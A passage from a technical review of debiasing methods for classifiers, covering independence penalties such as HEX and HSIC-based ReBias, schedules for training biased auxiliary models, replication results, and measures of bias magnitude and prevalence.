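An independence penalty compares the biased model's output with the final model's output, whereas weighting and combined predictions compare it with the correct label. Strict independence can conflict with the task, so how well the penalty works depends on which kind of independence it enforces.

### Zero correlation and independence

Suppose every training image has a shape s and a colour c, each coded as +1 or −1. The label equals the shape, both labels are equally common, and the colour matches the shape in 95% of images. The average of s · c is then 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. Since s and c both average zero, their covariance is also 0.9.

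A simple way to remove colour from a score is to subtract the part that colour predicts. Regressing s on c gives a slope of 0.9 and leaves f = s − 0.9c, whose covariance with colour is zero. But f still depends on colour. When c = +1, f is 0.1 in 95% of images and −1.9 in the rest. When c = −1, it is −0.1 in 95% of images and 1.9 in the rest. The average is zero for both colours, which is enough to make the covariance zero, but each value of f occurs with only one colour, so the score still identifies the colour. Independence would require f to have the same distribution for both colours.

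HEX, an early method, removes dependence by this kind of regression. Wang, He and colleagues (2019) developed it in *Learning Robust Representations by Projecting Superficial Statistics Out* to make image classifiers rely less on texture. In place of a biased model, they used a small module based on the grey-level co-occurrence matrix, which counts how often each pair of grey levels occurs in neighbouring pixels. They trained the module to recognise digits from four datasets, then tested its features with a simple classifier. The classifier identified the source dataset with 73.8% accuracy (chance is 25%) but the digit with only 16.1% (chance is 10%). With features from an ordinary network layer, the accuracies were 68.6% and 44.7%. The module therefore captured texture and little else, roughly as the recall and precision conditions require.

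For each batch, HEX works as follows:

1. Compute class scores F_A from the main network's features and the texture features together, and scores F_G from the texture features alone. Each is a matrix with one row per image and one column per class.
2. Compute F_L = (I − F_G (F_Gᵀ F_G)⁻¹ F_Gᵀ) F_A.
3. Update the network to reduce the task loss on F_L.

Step 2 regresses each column of F_A on the columns of F_G and keeps the residuals. If shape is the only column of F_A and colour is the only column of F_G, the result is again s − 0.9c. The matrix inverse in this regression requires a batch with more images than classes. At test time, the network uses the main features and replaces the texture features with zeros.

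Wang and colleagues tested HEX on PACS, which has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. They trained on three styles and tested on the fourth. Average accuracy was 70.2% with HEX and 67.0% with ordinary training. The best competing method reached 70.3%, but it required each training image to be labeled with its style.

They also describe several weaknesses of HEX. The texture module learns a little about digits, so the projection removes some information about the digits and slightly lowers accuracy on plain MNIST. The module can also learn nothing useful. Then the projection has nothing to remove, and HEX is the same as ordinary training. Performance also sometimes fluctuated dramatically during training.

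### The Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion

Covariance can detect any kind of dependence when applied to transformed outputs. In the example, f has zero covariance with colour, but f³ has a covariance of −0.34 with it. Greenfeld and Shalit (2019), in *Robust Learning with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion*, cite the general result that two variables are independent if every bounded continuous function of one has zero covariance with every such function of the other.

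Nobody can check every function, so HSIC uses kernels. A kernel k(u, u′) measures the similarity of two outputs and implicitly describes each output by a list of features. For the common Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖u − u′‖² / 2σ²), this list is infinite. HSIC is the sum of the squared covariances between the features of one model's output and the features of the other's. *Learning Representations for Independence Testing* (2024) notes that for a finite list this is the squared Frobenius norm of the covariance matrix (the sum of its squared entries). If each output is a single number, a linear kernel's only feature is that number, so HSIC is the squared covariance of the two outputs. With Gaussian kernels, HSIC is zero only if the outputs are independent.

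For a batch of n images x₁, …, x_n, let K_ij = k(f(x_i), f(x_j)) and L_ij = l(g(x_i), g(x_j)), where l is the kernel for the biased model's outputs. The usual estimate is

HSIC ≈ tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)², with H = I − (1/n) 11ᵀ.

Here 1 is a column of ones, and multiplying by H subtracts averages. The trace is the sum, over all pairs of images, of their centred similarity under f times their centred similarity under g. It is large when images with similar outputs from one model also have similar outputs from the other. For example, with a linear kernel and four images whose outputs from f are 1, 1, −1, −1, the estimate is 16/9 if g gives the same outputs and zero if g gives 1, −1, 1, −1.

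This estimate is somewhat too high on average, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Part of the reason is that every image is perfectly similar to itself under both models. ReBias uses a corrected version, in which K̃ and L̃ are K and L with zeros on the diagonal:

HSIC₁ = [tr(K̃L̃) + (1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 · 1ᵀK̃L̃1 / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3)).

HSIC also has no natural scale. *Linear cost mutual information estimation and independence test* (2025) points out that HSIC is not generally bounded by 1 and does not reach 1 when one variable determines the other. A penalty strength that suits one kernel may therefore be far too strong or too weak for another.

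### The ReBias objective

Let f be the final model, from a large class of networks F, and g the biased model, from a limited class G, such as networks that see only single pixels. In Mucsányi and colleagues' notation, ReBias solves

min over f in F, max over g in G, of L(f) − L(g) + λ · HSIC₁(f(X), g(X))

where L is the task loss. In practice, training alternates between two updates on each batch:

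1. Update f to reduce L(f) + λ · HSIC₁(f(X), g(X)).
2. Update g to reduce L(g) − λ_g · HSIC₁(f(X), g(X)).

Each update holds the other model fixed, and λ_g sets how strongly the penalty affects g. The released code updates each model once per batch.

The minus sign in step 2 makes the biased model g *more* dependent on the final model f. This is useful because a single biased model may capture only part of the bias cue. If g distinguished only warm colours from cool ones, f could be independent of g and still use the difference between red and orange. Step 2 would then move g towards using that difference, and step 1 would penalise f for using it. The maximum over g is meant to make f independent of every model in G. The task loss L(g) keeps g a working classifier, which addresses HEX's problem of a texture module that learns nothing useful.

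Mucsányi and colleagues describe the intended result as a final model outside G, meaning that no network restricted to tiny patches can reproduce it. Their conclusion that such a model can no longer use the simple cue is too strong, because a model that uses colour for most images and shape for the rest is also outside G.

### What the theory covers

Bahng and colleagues have a precise result for linear models. Let f(x) = Ax + a and g(x) = Bx + b, and let the inputs follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ. The argument takes three steps:

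1. The outputs f(X) and g(X) are jointly normal, because both are linear functions of the same normal input.
2. Their covariance is AΣBᵀ.
3. Jointly normal variables are independent exactly when their covariance is zero, so f(X) and g(X) are independent exactly when AΣBᵀ = 0.

For models with one output each and weight vectors u and v, the condition is uᵀΣv = 0, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the input features. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, this means u and v are orthogonal, so a model independent of one that uses only colour puts no weight on colour.

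In biased data, however, the features are correlated. Suppose the input has a shape feature and a colour feature, each with variance 1, and their covariance is 0.9. The colour model has weights v = (0, 1), so Σv = (0.9, 1). The shape model has weights u = (1, 0), so uᵀΣv = 0.9, which fails the condition uᵀΣv = 0. The weights that satisfy it are proportional to (1, −0.9), so requiring orthogonality under the data covariance produces a model that counts colour negatively.

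For non-linear networks, Bahng and colleagues interpret the penalty as metric learning, which trains a network to place some inputs close together and others far apart. Lowering HSIC pushes f's outputs for two images apart if g's outputs for them are similar, and pulls them together if g's outputs are very different. This separates a red 3 from a red 7 and brings a red 3 closer to a blue 3, as digit classification requires. But it also pushes apart two red 3s, and in a strongly biased dataset most pairs with the same colour also show the same digit. Bahng and colleagues acknowledge that there is no general theory for non-linear models.

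### When the penalty falls on the right model

This conflict is easy to calculate in the example with two shapes and two colours, where the biased model predicts colour perfectly (g = c). The table compares five possible final models. The Gaussian kernel has width σ = 1, and the last column uses a linear kernel within each label.

| Final model | Training accuracy | HSIC, linear kernel | HSIC, Gaussian kernel | HSIC given the label |
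|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape, s | 100% | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Colour, c | 95% | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.036 |
| Shape minus colour, s − 0.9c | 100% | 0 | 0.003 | 0.029 |
| Match between shape and colour, s · c | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.036 |
| Constant | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The shape model is the right one, but its unconditional penalty is 0.81 with the linear kernel. Its penalty and task loss are both lower than the colour model's, but the penalty is lower still for s − 0.9c. That model's score has the correct sign on every image, but it is only 0.1 from zero on aligned images, compared with 1.9 on conflicting ones. A small error in recognising the shape would therefore make it misclassify aligned images. Clark and colleagues observed a similar reversed bias in their Dependent test, where the final model learned to cancel the biased one.

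Gaussian kernels detect that s − 0.9c depends on colour, but complete independence would be worse. A predicted class that is independent of colour matches the colour in half of the images. Because the label differs from the colour in only 5% of images, the prediction can match the label in at most 55%. The corresponding limit for Biased MNIST at ρ = 0.999 is about 10.1%.

Bahng and colleagues respond to this conflict by arguing that the HSIC term is only a regulariser, so the task loss can outweigh it. Their results show that it does. ReBias classified 100% of test images correctly when the colours followed the training pattern, far above the limit for a model independent of colour. ReBias may reduce the use of colour, but the final model is still far from independent of colour in the training data.

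### Independence given the label

A different penalty would penalise dependence between f(X) and g(X) only among images with the same label. In the example, every image labelled +1 has s = +1, so the shape model's output is constant within each label and has zero covariance with colour. The colour model's output still varies within each label, with variance 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, and its HSIC with a linear kernel is 0.19² = 0.036. The conditional penalty therefore avoids the conflict with the task and also penalises s − 0.9c. It requires no bias labels if the biased model's output is used in place of the bias cue.

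Whether the conditional version is right in general depends on how the data arose. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call a predictor *counterfactually invariant* if changing the bias cue, with everything else that it does not influence left alone, never changes the prediction. They derive which form of independence such a predictor must satisfy:

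- If the label causes the input, its output must be independent of the bias cue given the label. For example, a viewer's rating of a film influences the wording of their review, and the bias cue is the film's genre.
- If the input causes the label, and a hidden common cause links the label to the bias cue, its output must be independent of the bias cue overall. For example, readers vote on whether a product review is helpful, and the bias cue is how positive the review sounds. Book reviewers might write more positive reviews, and their readers might also vote "helpful" more often.
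- If the input causes the label, and the link arises purely from which examples ended up in the dataset, its output must again be independent of the bias cue given the label.

Veitch and colleagues warn that independence overall and independence given the label are generally incompatible, and that enforcing the wrong one may remove more information than necessary. Fairness researchers call the first demographic parity and the second equalised odds. Biased MNIST resembles the film reviews, since the digit determines what is drawn and the researchers then chose a colour to go with it. That suggests using independence given the label, but ReBias uses independence overall.

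*Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) shows that even the right form of independence, conditional independence, implies nothing about how close a predictor is to counterfactual invariance. For example, suppose each image also has a random texture r, equal to +1 or −1. The score r · c is independent of colour given the label, but changing the colour always flips its sign.

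At ρ = 0.999, the conditional penalty would also give almost no information in most updates. Within a label, the biased model's output varies mainly because of conflicting images, and about three in four batches of 256 images contain none. The unconditional penalty can use differences between aligned images in every batch, but the task requires those same differences.

Another way to avoid the conflict is to penalise a model when its errors depend on the input. Greenfeld and Shalit train a model so that its residual, the difference between the label and its prediction, is independent of the input, again measured by HSIC. A perfect shape model has a residual of zero everywhere and gets no penalty, while a colour model is penalised because its residuals depend on the image. This method needs no biased model, but a network that has memorised its training data also has residuals of zero, so the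 penalty cannot distinguish it from one that has learned the shape.

### Results

Bahng and colleagues report these unbiased accuracies on Biased MNIST.

| Share of aligned images, ρ | Ordinary training | HEX | Learned-Mixin | RUBi | ReBias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 10.4% | 10.8% | 12.1% | 13.7% | 22.7% |
| 0.997 | 33.4% | 16.6% | 50.2% | 43.0% | 64.2% |
| 0.995 | 72.1% | 19.7% | 78.2% | 90.4% | 76.0% |
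| 0.990 | 89.1% | 24.7% | 88.3% | 93.6% | 88.1% |

ReBias has the highest average, 62.7% compared with 60.2% for RUBi, because it does better at the two strongest correlations. At a correlation of 0.995, RUBi is more than 14 points better than ReBias, and at 0.990 ReBias is slightly worse than ordinary training. ReBias's largest gain over ordinary training, at 0.997, is also uncertain because the result for ordinary training has a reported error of ±12.1 points.

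Learned-Mixin showed a reversed bias. At 0.990, it reached 88.3% accuracy on test images with random colours but only 33.6% on those with the training colours. About 10% of the randomly coloured images are aligned, so the two scores imply roughly 33% accuracy on aligned images and 94% on conflicting ones. On the images with training colours, ReBias stayed at 100% and RUBi at 99.4% or more.

HEX did worse than ordinary training at all but the strongest correlation. Its module measures grey levels, so it detects colour poorly. On Coloured MNIST, Nam and colleagues found that HEX had an unbiased accuracy of 41.38% when 99.5% of images were aligned, compared with 35.34% for ordinary training. When 95% were aligned, HEX had 70.44% and ordinary training had 77.63%.

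The gains on photographs and video are smaller. On nine-class ImageNet, accuracy was 90.5 ± 1.7% with ReBias and 88.8 ± 0.6% with ordinary training, on a measure that gives more weight to rare combinations of texture and class. This 1.7-point gain is no larger than the uncertainty in the ReBias score. Ordinary test accuracy also rose, from 90.8% to 91.9%. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that standard networks tend to misclassify, accuracy rose more, from 24.9% to 29.6%.

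For video, accuracy rose from 18.9% to 22.4% on the mimed actions in Mimetics and from 54.5% to 55.8% on the ordinary Kinetics test. On the same two tests, RUBi scored 13.4% and 22.4%, and Learned-Mixin scored 11.4% and 12.3%, where guessing would give 10%. Learned-Mixin barely beat guessing even on Kinetics, which resembles its training data, so its training had probably failed, and the comparison is weak evidence of how well the method can work.

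The comparisons with RUBi and Learned-Mixin are doubtful for another reason. Bahng and colleagues adapted both methods from language tasks to images. While trying to reproduce ReBias, Chakraborty and Das (2021), in *RC2020 Report*, found that the released code for Learned-Mixin did not combine the two models' predictions, although this is the method's central idea, and that the code for RUBi used a different optimisation strategy from the original. The code for HEX was not available.

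### The replication

Chakraborty and Das reran Biased MNIST with the released code and added four weaker correlations. The table shows unbiased accuracy, averaged over three runs.

| Share of aligned images, ρ | Ordinary training | RUBi | ReBias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 10.17% | 10.36% | 21.11% |
| 0.997 | 48.55% | 35.49% | 61.99% |
| 0.995 | 73.04% | 65.81% | 75.79% |
| 0.990 | 88.05% | 84.41% | 87.61% |
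| 0.980 | 93.60% | 92.66% | 93.48% |
| 0.950 | 96.87% | 96.64% | 96.54% |
| 0.900 | 98.09% | 97.89% | 97.90% |
| 0.850 | 98.41% | 98.46% | 98.24% |

Their results differ from the original ones by more than the 1% they report. ReBias's scores are within about two points of the originals. Ordinary training at 0.997 scored 15 points higher than in the original, so the gain from ReBias fell from 31 points to 13. RUBi at 0.995 scored almost 25 points lower, which removes its advantage over ReBias. At 0.990 and below, ordinary training was slightly better than ReBias every time. ReBias helped only when fewer than about one image in a hundred was conflicting.

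The ImageNet experiment failed. Their graphics card had too little memory for the original batches of 128 images, so they used batches of 16, and ReBias's gradients grew out of control after the first pass over the data. Adding up gradients over eight small batches did not help. This is unsurprising because HSIC compares pairs of images, and eight batches of 16 contain only 960 distinct pairs, compared with 8,128 in one batch of 128. Bahng and colleagues confirmed to them that HSIC needs a large batch.

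But batch size may not fully explain the failed run. The replication's biased model, which used no HSIC term, scored 79.91% on the ordinary ImageNet test but 0% on the unbiased measure, where the original scored 65.9%. Such a large difference suggests a fault elsewhere in the training or evaluation, so the run is weak evidence against ReBias on ImageNet.

Chakraborty and Das also expect the patch-based version of ReBias to help mainly with texture-like cues. This fits the results on faces with gender as the bias cue, where it gave no improvement.

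### Recent uses of independence measures

The number of pairs HSIC compares grows with the square of the batch size, so larger batches quickly require much more computation. *Linear cost mutual information estimation and independence test* proposes a measure whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of examples, and which performs similarly to HSIC in independence tests. It might make large batches more practical in a method like ReBias, but a measure that works well in independence tests may not provide useful gradients for training.

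*Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) uses HSIC with a Gaussian kernel to evaluate machine unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of chosen training examples from a finished model. Because HSIC is used only for evaluation, it does not change what the model learns, which avoids the conflict between the penalty and the task loss.

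## Training the biased model first or at the same time

ReBias updates its two models in turn, whereas Just Train Twice finishes with its first network before training the second. However a method uses the biased model, its designer has to choose one of three schedules:

- *Frozen*: train the biased model first, fix it, then train the final model against it.
- *Parallel*: train both models together, but let only the final model respond to the other one.
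- *Mutual*: train both models together and let each respond to the other.

Learning from Failure uses the parallel schedule, as do the product of experts in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2020) and the weighting method in *Echoes* (Hu, Tu and Sang, 2023). *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2020) and *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training* (Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues, 2021) use the mutual schedule.

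| Schedule | Weighting examples | Combining predictions | Enforcing independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Just Train Twice | Two-step product of experts, Learned-Mixin, DRiFt, weak learners | – |
| Parallel | Learning from Failure, debiased focal loss, Echoes | End-to-end product of experts | – |
| Mutual | Self-debiasing (Ghaddar and colleagues) | Mixed-capacity ensembles | ReBias |

With a frozen biased model, the example weights are fixed before the final model starts training, so a person can inspect them to look for wrong labels. But someone has to stop the biased model's training before it memorises the conflicting examples. If training stops too early, the model still misclassifies some aligned examples, and there are far more of those. The BFFHQ face dataset has 19,200 training images, of which 96 (0.5%) are conflicting. A biased model that got just 2% of the aligned images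 wrong would add about 380 of them to the error set.

*Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (2020) reduces the risk of memorisation by training the biased model on a small random subset and using its predictions only on the remaining examples. Fazla and Hashemi still use the frozen schedule, training their biased model for a set number of passes and freezing it before they train the other model.

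Training both models at the same time requires no separate stopping point for the biased model, but that model keeps training and may eventually fit the conflicting examples. In the earlier example from Learning from Failure, a conflicting image had a weight of 0.76. If the biased model memorised that image and gave its correct label a probability of 0.95 instead of 0.02, the weight would fall to 0.04, about the same as for an aligned image. The weights are also uninformative at the start, before either model has learned much, so the final model's first updates resemble ordinary training.

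In a mutual schedule, the biased model can adapt as the final model changes. *Diffusing DeBias* describes DebiAN, in which an auxiliary network searches for biases the classifier has learned so far, and the two networks take turns training. Training can become unstable because each model's objective changes whenever the other model does.

### Training a product of experts end to end

In each step, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues train the biased model on its own cross-entropy and the final model on the cross-entropy of the product. If the two models share a sentence encoder, the biased model's loss does not update it, since that would teach the final model the bias cue. They also propose *debiased focal loss*, which weights examples instead:

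loss = −(1 − b_y)^γ · log p_y

Here b_y and p_y are the probabilities that the biased and final models give to the correct class. With γ = 1, the weight is simply 1 − b_y. With the default γ = 2, an example with b_y = 0.9 has a weight of 0.01 instead of 0.10.

The next table compares their results with those of the earlier two-step methods. All the final models are BERT.

| Method | Schedule | MultiNLI | HANS |
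|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 84.5% | 61.9% |
| Product of experts | Parallel | 84.2% | 66.3% |
| Product of experts | Frozen | 83.0% | 67.9% |
| Weighting, γ = 2 | Parallel | 84.0% | 69.3% |
| Weighting, γ = 1 | Frozen | 83.5% | 69.2% |

The schedules give similar results, but the comparison is not controlled. The parallel versions used a different biased model, whose features included similarities between BERT's representations of the words, and the weighting results also use different values of γ. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues claim only that end-to-end training is convenient.

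They also trained against two biased models at once by multiplying the main model's predictions by those of both biased models. Using a hypothesis-only model alone raised accuracy from 77.6% to 79.2% on MultiNLI pairs that such a model gets wrong, but lowered it from 61.9% to 60.4% on HANS. Adding a biased model for word overlap and syntax gave 78.6% on those MultiNLI pairs and 68.0% on HANS. The combination therefore kept most of the benefit for each cue, though someone had to specify both cues in advance.

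Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, come closer to isolating the effect of the training schedule. They used debiased focal loss with the same kind of small BERT as the biased model in both versions, frozen in one and trained end to end in the other, and ran each version with five random seeds. The table shows accuracy on the HANS pairs that contradict the overlap rules.

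| Training | Lexical overlap | Subsequence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38.9 ± 18.8% | 6.5 ± 3.0% |
| Frozen biased model | 75.3 ± 4.8% | 45.9 ± 6.9% |
| End to end | 74.0 ± 5.8% | 57.6 ± 9.6% |

End-to-end training may have helped on the subsequence pairs, but results varied widely between runs, and there was no such advantage on the lexical-overlap pairs. The schedule also made almost no difference to how easily a linear classifier could detect word overlap from the final model's internal representations. Although both versions were better at resisting this cue than a model given ordinary training, the cue was easier to detect in them. They scored 4.8 and 4.9 on a measure where higher means easier, compared with 3.2 after ordinary training.

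### Letting a small model absorb the bias

Clark and colleagues train a small model and a large one together, without telling either what the bias cue is. Let l be the small model's output, h the large model's and π the frequency of each class in the training data. The combined prediction is

c = softmax(log h + log l + log π)

and training minimises

CE(c) + w · CE(softmax(log l + log π)), with w = 0.2.

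At test time, the prediction is softmax(log h + log π). Either model could learn the bias cue, but the extra loss rewards the small model for doing so, and the large model then gains little from learning it too. The combined loss also updates the small model, so when the large model learns to classify a conflicting example, the small model is under less pressure to memorise it.

This separation may be incomplete, so the method also encourages the two models to be independent given the label. Suppose two classes are equally common and both models use colour, which favours one class by 9 to 1. The product then gives odds of 81 to 1 instead of 9 to 1, and the loss on exceptions is very high. Training can reduce this loss by removing colour from one of the models. To stop the models from scaling down their predictions instead, the method fits a small classifier to each model's output in every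 batch, so that each output is close to the best prediction that model could make alone. Gradients pass through this fitting step, which needs batches of at least 256 examples and roughly doubles the training time for a ResNet-18, but adds only about 30% for BERT.

The table gives accuracy on tests where the bias cue misleads. In the digit data, the background matches the digit in 90% of training images. The animal test contains photographs in which fewer than 5% of small patches point to the right animal.

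| Test | Ordinary training | Joint training, no independence step | Full method | Frozen model of the known bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits on coloured backgrounds | 67.8% | 78.8% | 81.2% | 84.6% |
| VQA-CP v2 | 57.7% | 37.3% | 66.1% | 70.3% |
| MultiNLI, hard pairs | 75.6% | 77.2% | 77.6% | 79.8% |
| HANS | 61.0% | 64.3% | 64.4% | 67.9% |
| Animals, misleading backgrounds | 78.4% | 81.0% | 80.0% | 87.7% |

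The independence step was essential for visual question answering, made little difference on text and slightly reduced accuracy on the animal data. Using the small model to rule out very unlikely answers at test time raised the VQA-CP score further, to 68.4%. The value of w came from experiments on data with the same shift as the test sets, though the same value was used for every task.

The biased models in the last column were built with knowledge of the bias, so that column does not show that freezing is better. Clark and colleagues also tried training their own small models first and freezing them. They report that this "always leads to poor performance", sometimes close to random guessing, but give no figures. They attribute this to the small models having learned much more than the bias. The one for animals, for example, reached about 81% accuracy when trained alone. Freezing does work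 with some small models, as the weak learners show, so the result probably depends on how strong the small model is. Joint training still needs the two models to differ in capacity. When both had the same architecture, the results were consistently poor.

### Feedback from the final model

Ghaddar and colleagues provide a more direct test of feedback. Their biased model is a small classifier that reads the third layer of BERT, the final model. They give each example two weights:

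- In the final model's training, the weight is 1 − b_y if b_y is above 0.8, and 1 otherwise.
- In the biased model's training, the weight is p_y if p_y is below 0.5, and 1 otherwise.

The biased model learns less from examples that are still hard for the final model, so it should keep relying on easy patterns. The method also adds noise to the words that the biased model relies on most.

| Training | MultiNLI | HANS | FEVER Symmetric | PAWS |
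|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5% | 62.4% | 55.1% | 33.5% |
| Full method | 83.2% | 71.2% | 63.8% | 46.5% |
| Without feedback to the biased model | 81.5% | 64.6% | 60.3% | 39.7% |

Without the feedback, the biased model's training accuracy rose from 70.8% to 85.7% on FEVER and from 67.9% to 69.7% on MultiNLI. The biased model had probably learned more of the task, so the final model gave too little weight to useful examples. This is good evidence that feedback helps in this design. But even without the second weight, the biased model takes its input from a layer of the final model, so the last row is not a purely parallel schedule. The settings were also tuned on the challenge sets.

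### Keeping the biased model from learning the exceptions

Hu and colleagues checked whether biased models stay biased as they train. They trained one network with ordinary cross-entropy and another with generalised cross-entropy, the loss used in Learning from Failure, for 30 passes over CelebA and UrbanCars. Each dataset had two bias cues, and they measured the error rate on every training group after each pass. The error rates fell on all groups, including the conflicting ones, so the models became worse at telling aligned and conflicting examples apart. Stopping after one or two passes did not work well, because both models still misclassified some aligned images.

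Their method, Echoes, keeps the parallel schedule but changes the biased model's training:

1. Start with a weight of 1 for every example.
2. After each pass, halve the weight of every example that the biased model misclassifies. Skip classes where its error rate is still high, since it has not yet learned their bias cue.
3. Train the final model with the inverse of these weights, rescaled so that each class has the same total weight.

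Before rescaling, an example that the biased model has misclassified five times has a weight of 1/32 in the biased model's training and 32 in the final model's. The biased model thus becomes less and less likely to memorise the example.

The table shows results for a ResNet-18. The CelebA task is to recognise smiling, with gender and age as the bias cues. In BFFHQ, 0.5% of the training images are conflicting. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, then the average over groups.

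| Method | UrbanCars | CelebA | BFFHQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 19.2% / 60.6% | 36.0% / 76.0% | 35.6% / 72.8% |
| Learning from Failure | 35.7% / 64.0% | 35.5% / 75.0% | 33.2% / 73.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 33.3% / 69.5% | 38.7% / 77.8% | 40.8% / 76.0% |
| Echoes | 48.5% / 63.2% | 58.7% / 69.5% | 48.8% / 71.7% |

Echoes has the best worst-group accuracy on all three datasets but the lowest average accuracy on two of them. On new test images, its biased model was only slightly more biased than the one trained with generalised cross-entropy, getting 45.3% of conflicting UrbanCars images right compared with 49.9%. So most of the benefit probably comes from the biased model not memorising the training examples.

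The comparison may be too favourable to Echoes. Hu and colleagues had no validation data with bias labels and reported results from the last training pass for every method, but Just Train Twice needs such data to choose when to stop training. Group DRO, which uses bias labels during training, reached only 37.9% on the worst CelebA group, which suggests that the other methods could have done better with more tuning. Echoes also replaces the weighting formula of Learning from Failure, so the improvement does not come from the biased model alone. Its weighting rule has no upper limit, so a mislabelled image that the biased model got wrong ten times would have 1,024 times the weight of an image in the same class that the model always got right.

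The UrbanCars results may not carry over to large pretrained models. When Mertia and colleagues trained classifiers on fixed CLIP features, most debiasing methods had lower worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars than a linear classifier with no debiasing.

### Fixed and recomputed error sets

Liu and colleagues argue that interleaving the updates of the two models, as Learning from Failure does, generally destabilises training. But their evidence is about CVaR DRO, which has no separate biased model and instead recomputes at every step which examples to train on, taking the fraction α with the highest current loss.

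On Waterbirds, where the best α was 0.2, the share of waterbirds on land that CVaR DRO selected swung widely during training and fell as low as 20%, while the share for Just Train Twice stayed at 87.5%. Such swings would be expected, because as the model learns the conflicting examples, their loss falls and they drop out of the selection, and the model can then return to the bias cue. On CelebA, the best α was below 0.01, so CVaR DRO selected only 13% of the blond men, while Just Train Twice's fixed error set contained nearly 95%. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 64.4% with CVaR DRO and 81.1% with Just Train Twice.

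To test recomputing the error set within their own method, they replaced it at regular intervals with the final model's current mistakes and retuned the settings each time.

| Passes between updates | Worst-group accuracy, Waterbirds | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77.1% | 89.2% |
| 20 | 72.1% | 86.3% |
| 30 | 86.8% | 91.4% |
| 50 | 88.6% | 93.1% |
| Never | 86.7% | 93.3% |

Updating the error set frequently clearly did harm, but updating it every 50 passes gave slightly better worst-group accuracy than never updating it. The problem therefore seems to be how often the error set changes, at least on this dataset.

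These experiments provide little evidence about Learning from Failure, because its weights respond to the final model in the opposite way. As the final model learns a conflicting image that the biased model still gets wrong, the image's weight rises, from 0.76 to 0.97 in the earlier example. Just Train Twice beats Learning from Failure on Waterbirds, but the two methods also differ in their loss functions and weights. When *Diffusing DeBias* put a frozen biased model into Learning from Failure, it changed that model's architecture and training data as well. A controlled test would train Learning from Failure twice with the same biased model, once frozen and once still learning, but neither study reports one.

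## Whether being different means being right

Whichever schedule a designer chooses, a final model can differ from the biased one and still be wrong. It could rely on another bias cue, for example. The argument that difference leads to the task cue has four premises:

1. The biased model captures the bias cue.
2. It captures little of the task cue.
3. The data, or something added to them, separate the two cues.
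4. Once the final model avoids the bias cue, what remains for it to use is the task cue.

If all four hold, a final model that fits the labels and differs from the biased model must use the task cue. The first two restate the recall and precision conditions. Any of the four can fail without the training loss showing it.

### Weak and rare biases

Every colour in Biased MNIST predicts a digit, so every image either follows the pattern or breaks it. Real datasets may be less orderly. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, measured how strongly each value of a bias cue predicts the label, and how many examples have such a value. For a value a of the bias cue b, their *bias magnitude* is

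ρ(a) = KL(P(y), P(y | b = a)) = Σ_y P(y) · log[P(y) / P(y | b = a)]

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. *Bias prevalence* is the share of examples whose cue value has a magnitude above a chosen threshold.

When the ten digits are equally common, a colour has a magnitude of 3.2 if 98% of the images in that colour show the same digit, and 0.37 if 50% do. The comparison with P(y) matters because a raw percentage can mislead. If 95% of all online comments are harmless, about 95% of those containing the word "table" are probably harmless too, even though the word is unrelated to whether a comment is harmless.

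Kuang and colleagues applied these measures to COCO, a large collection of photographs in which skateboards are correlated with men, and to COMPAS, a set of criminal records in which race is correlated with a commercial tool's risk scores. With a threshold of 0.1, the prevalence was 0.08 in COCO and 0.15 in COMPAS, compared with 1 in the usual benchmarks.

Arithmetic explains part of the difference. Suppose half of the people in a photo collection are men, 5% of the photographs contain a skateboard, and 90% of the people in those photographs are men. Then about 48% of the people in the other photographs are men, so the absence of a skateboard barely helps predict a person's gender. Kuang and colleagues prove that both values of a two-valued cue can be very strong predictors only if they are about as common as the labels they predict. Some real data meet this condition. In the paper's plots,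 CelebA has the same pattern as the benchmarks when the label is heavy make-up and the bias cue is gender.

An example is *bias-neutral* if the value of its bias cue does not predict the label. When most examples are bias-neutral, the biased model trains mostly on images without a shortcut and learns the task from them. Its loss on these images is then low, so Learning from Failure gives them little weight, as it does with aligned images. These images are very useful, though, because only the task cue predicts their labels.

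The next table gives unbiased accuracy for four kinds of training data. A strong bias means that 98% of the images with a given colour or corruption belong to one class, and a weak bias means that 50% do.

| Training data | Coloured MNIST, ordinary | LfF | LfF with DiD | Corrupted CIFAR-10, ordinary | LfF | LfF with DiD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten values strongly biased | 53.38% | 64.59% | 68.00% | 35.43% | 39.04% | 41.55% |
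| One value strongly biased | 89.82% | 63.35% | 89.12% | 65.05% | 54.15% | 63.06% |
| All ten values weakly biased | 91.73% | 69.74% | 91.15% | 64.29% | 55.44% | 62.78% |
| No bias | 94.14% | 70.19% | 93.18% | 67.91% | 52.04% | 57.29% |

Learning from Failure beat ordinary training only on the kind of bias that benchmarks contain. On Coloured MNIST, it lost 26 points when one colour was biased and 24 when none was. A designer who applies it in case the data are biased could therefore make the model much worse.

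The paper's remedy, *Debias in Destruction* (DiD), trains the biased model on inputs after a transformation has destroyed the task cue. The final model still trains on intact inputs. For most images, the transformation shuffles square patches of the picture, which breaks up shapes but keeps colours. For text, it shuffles the words.

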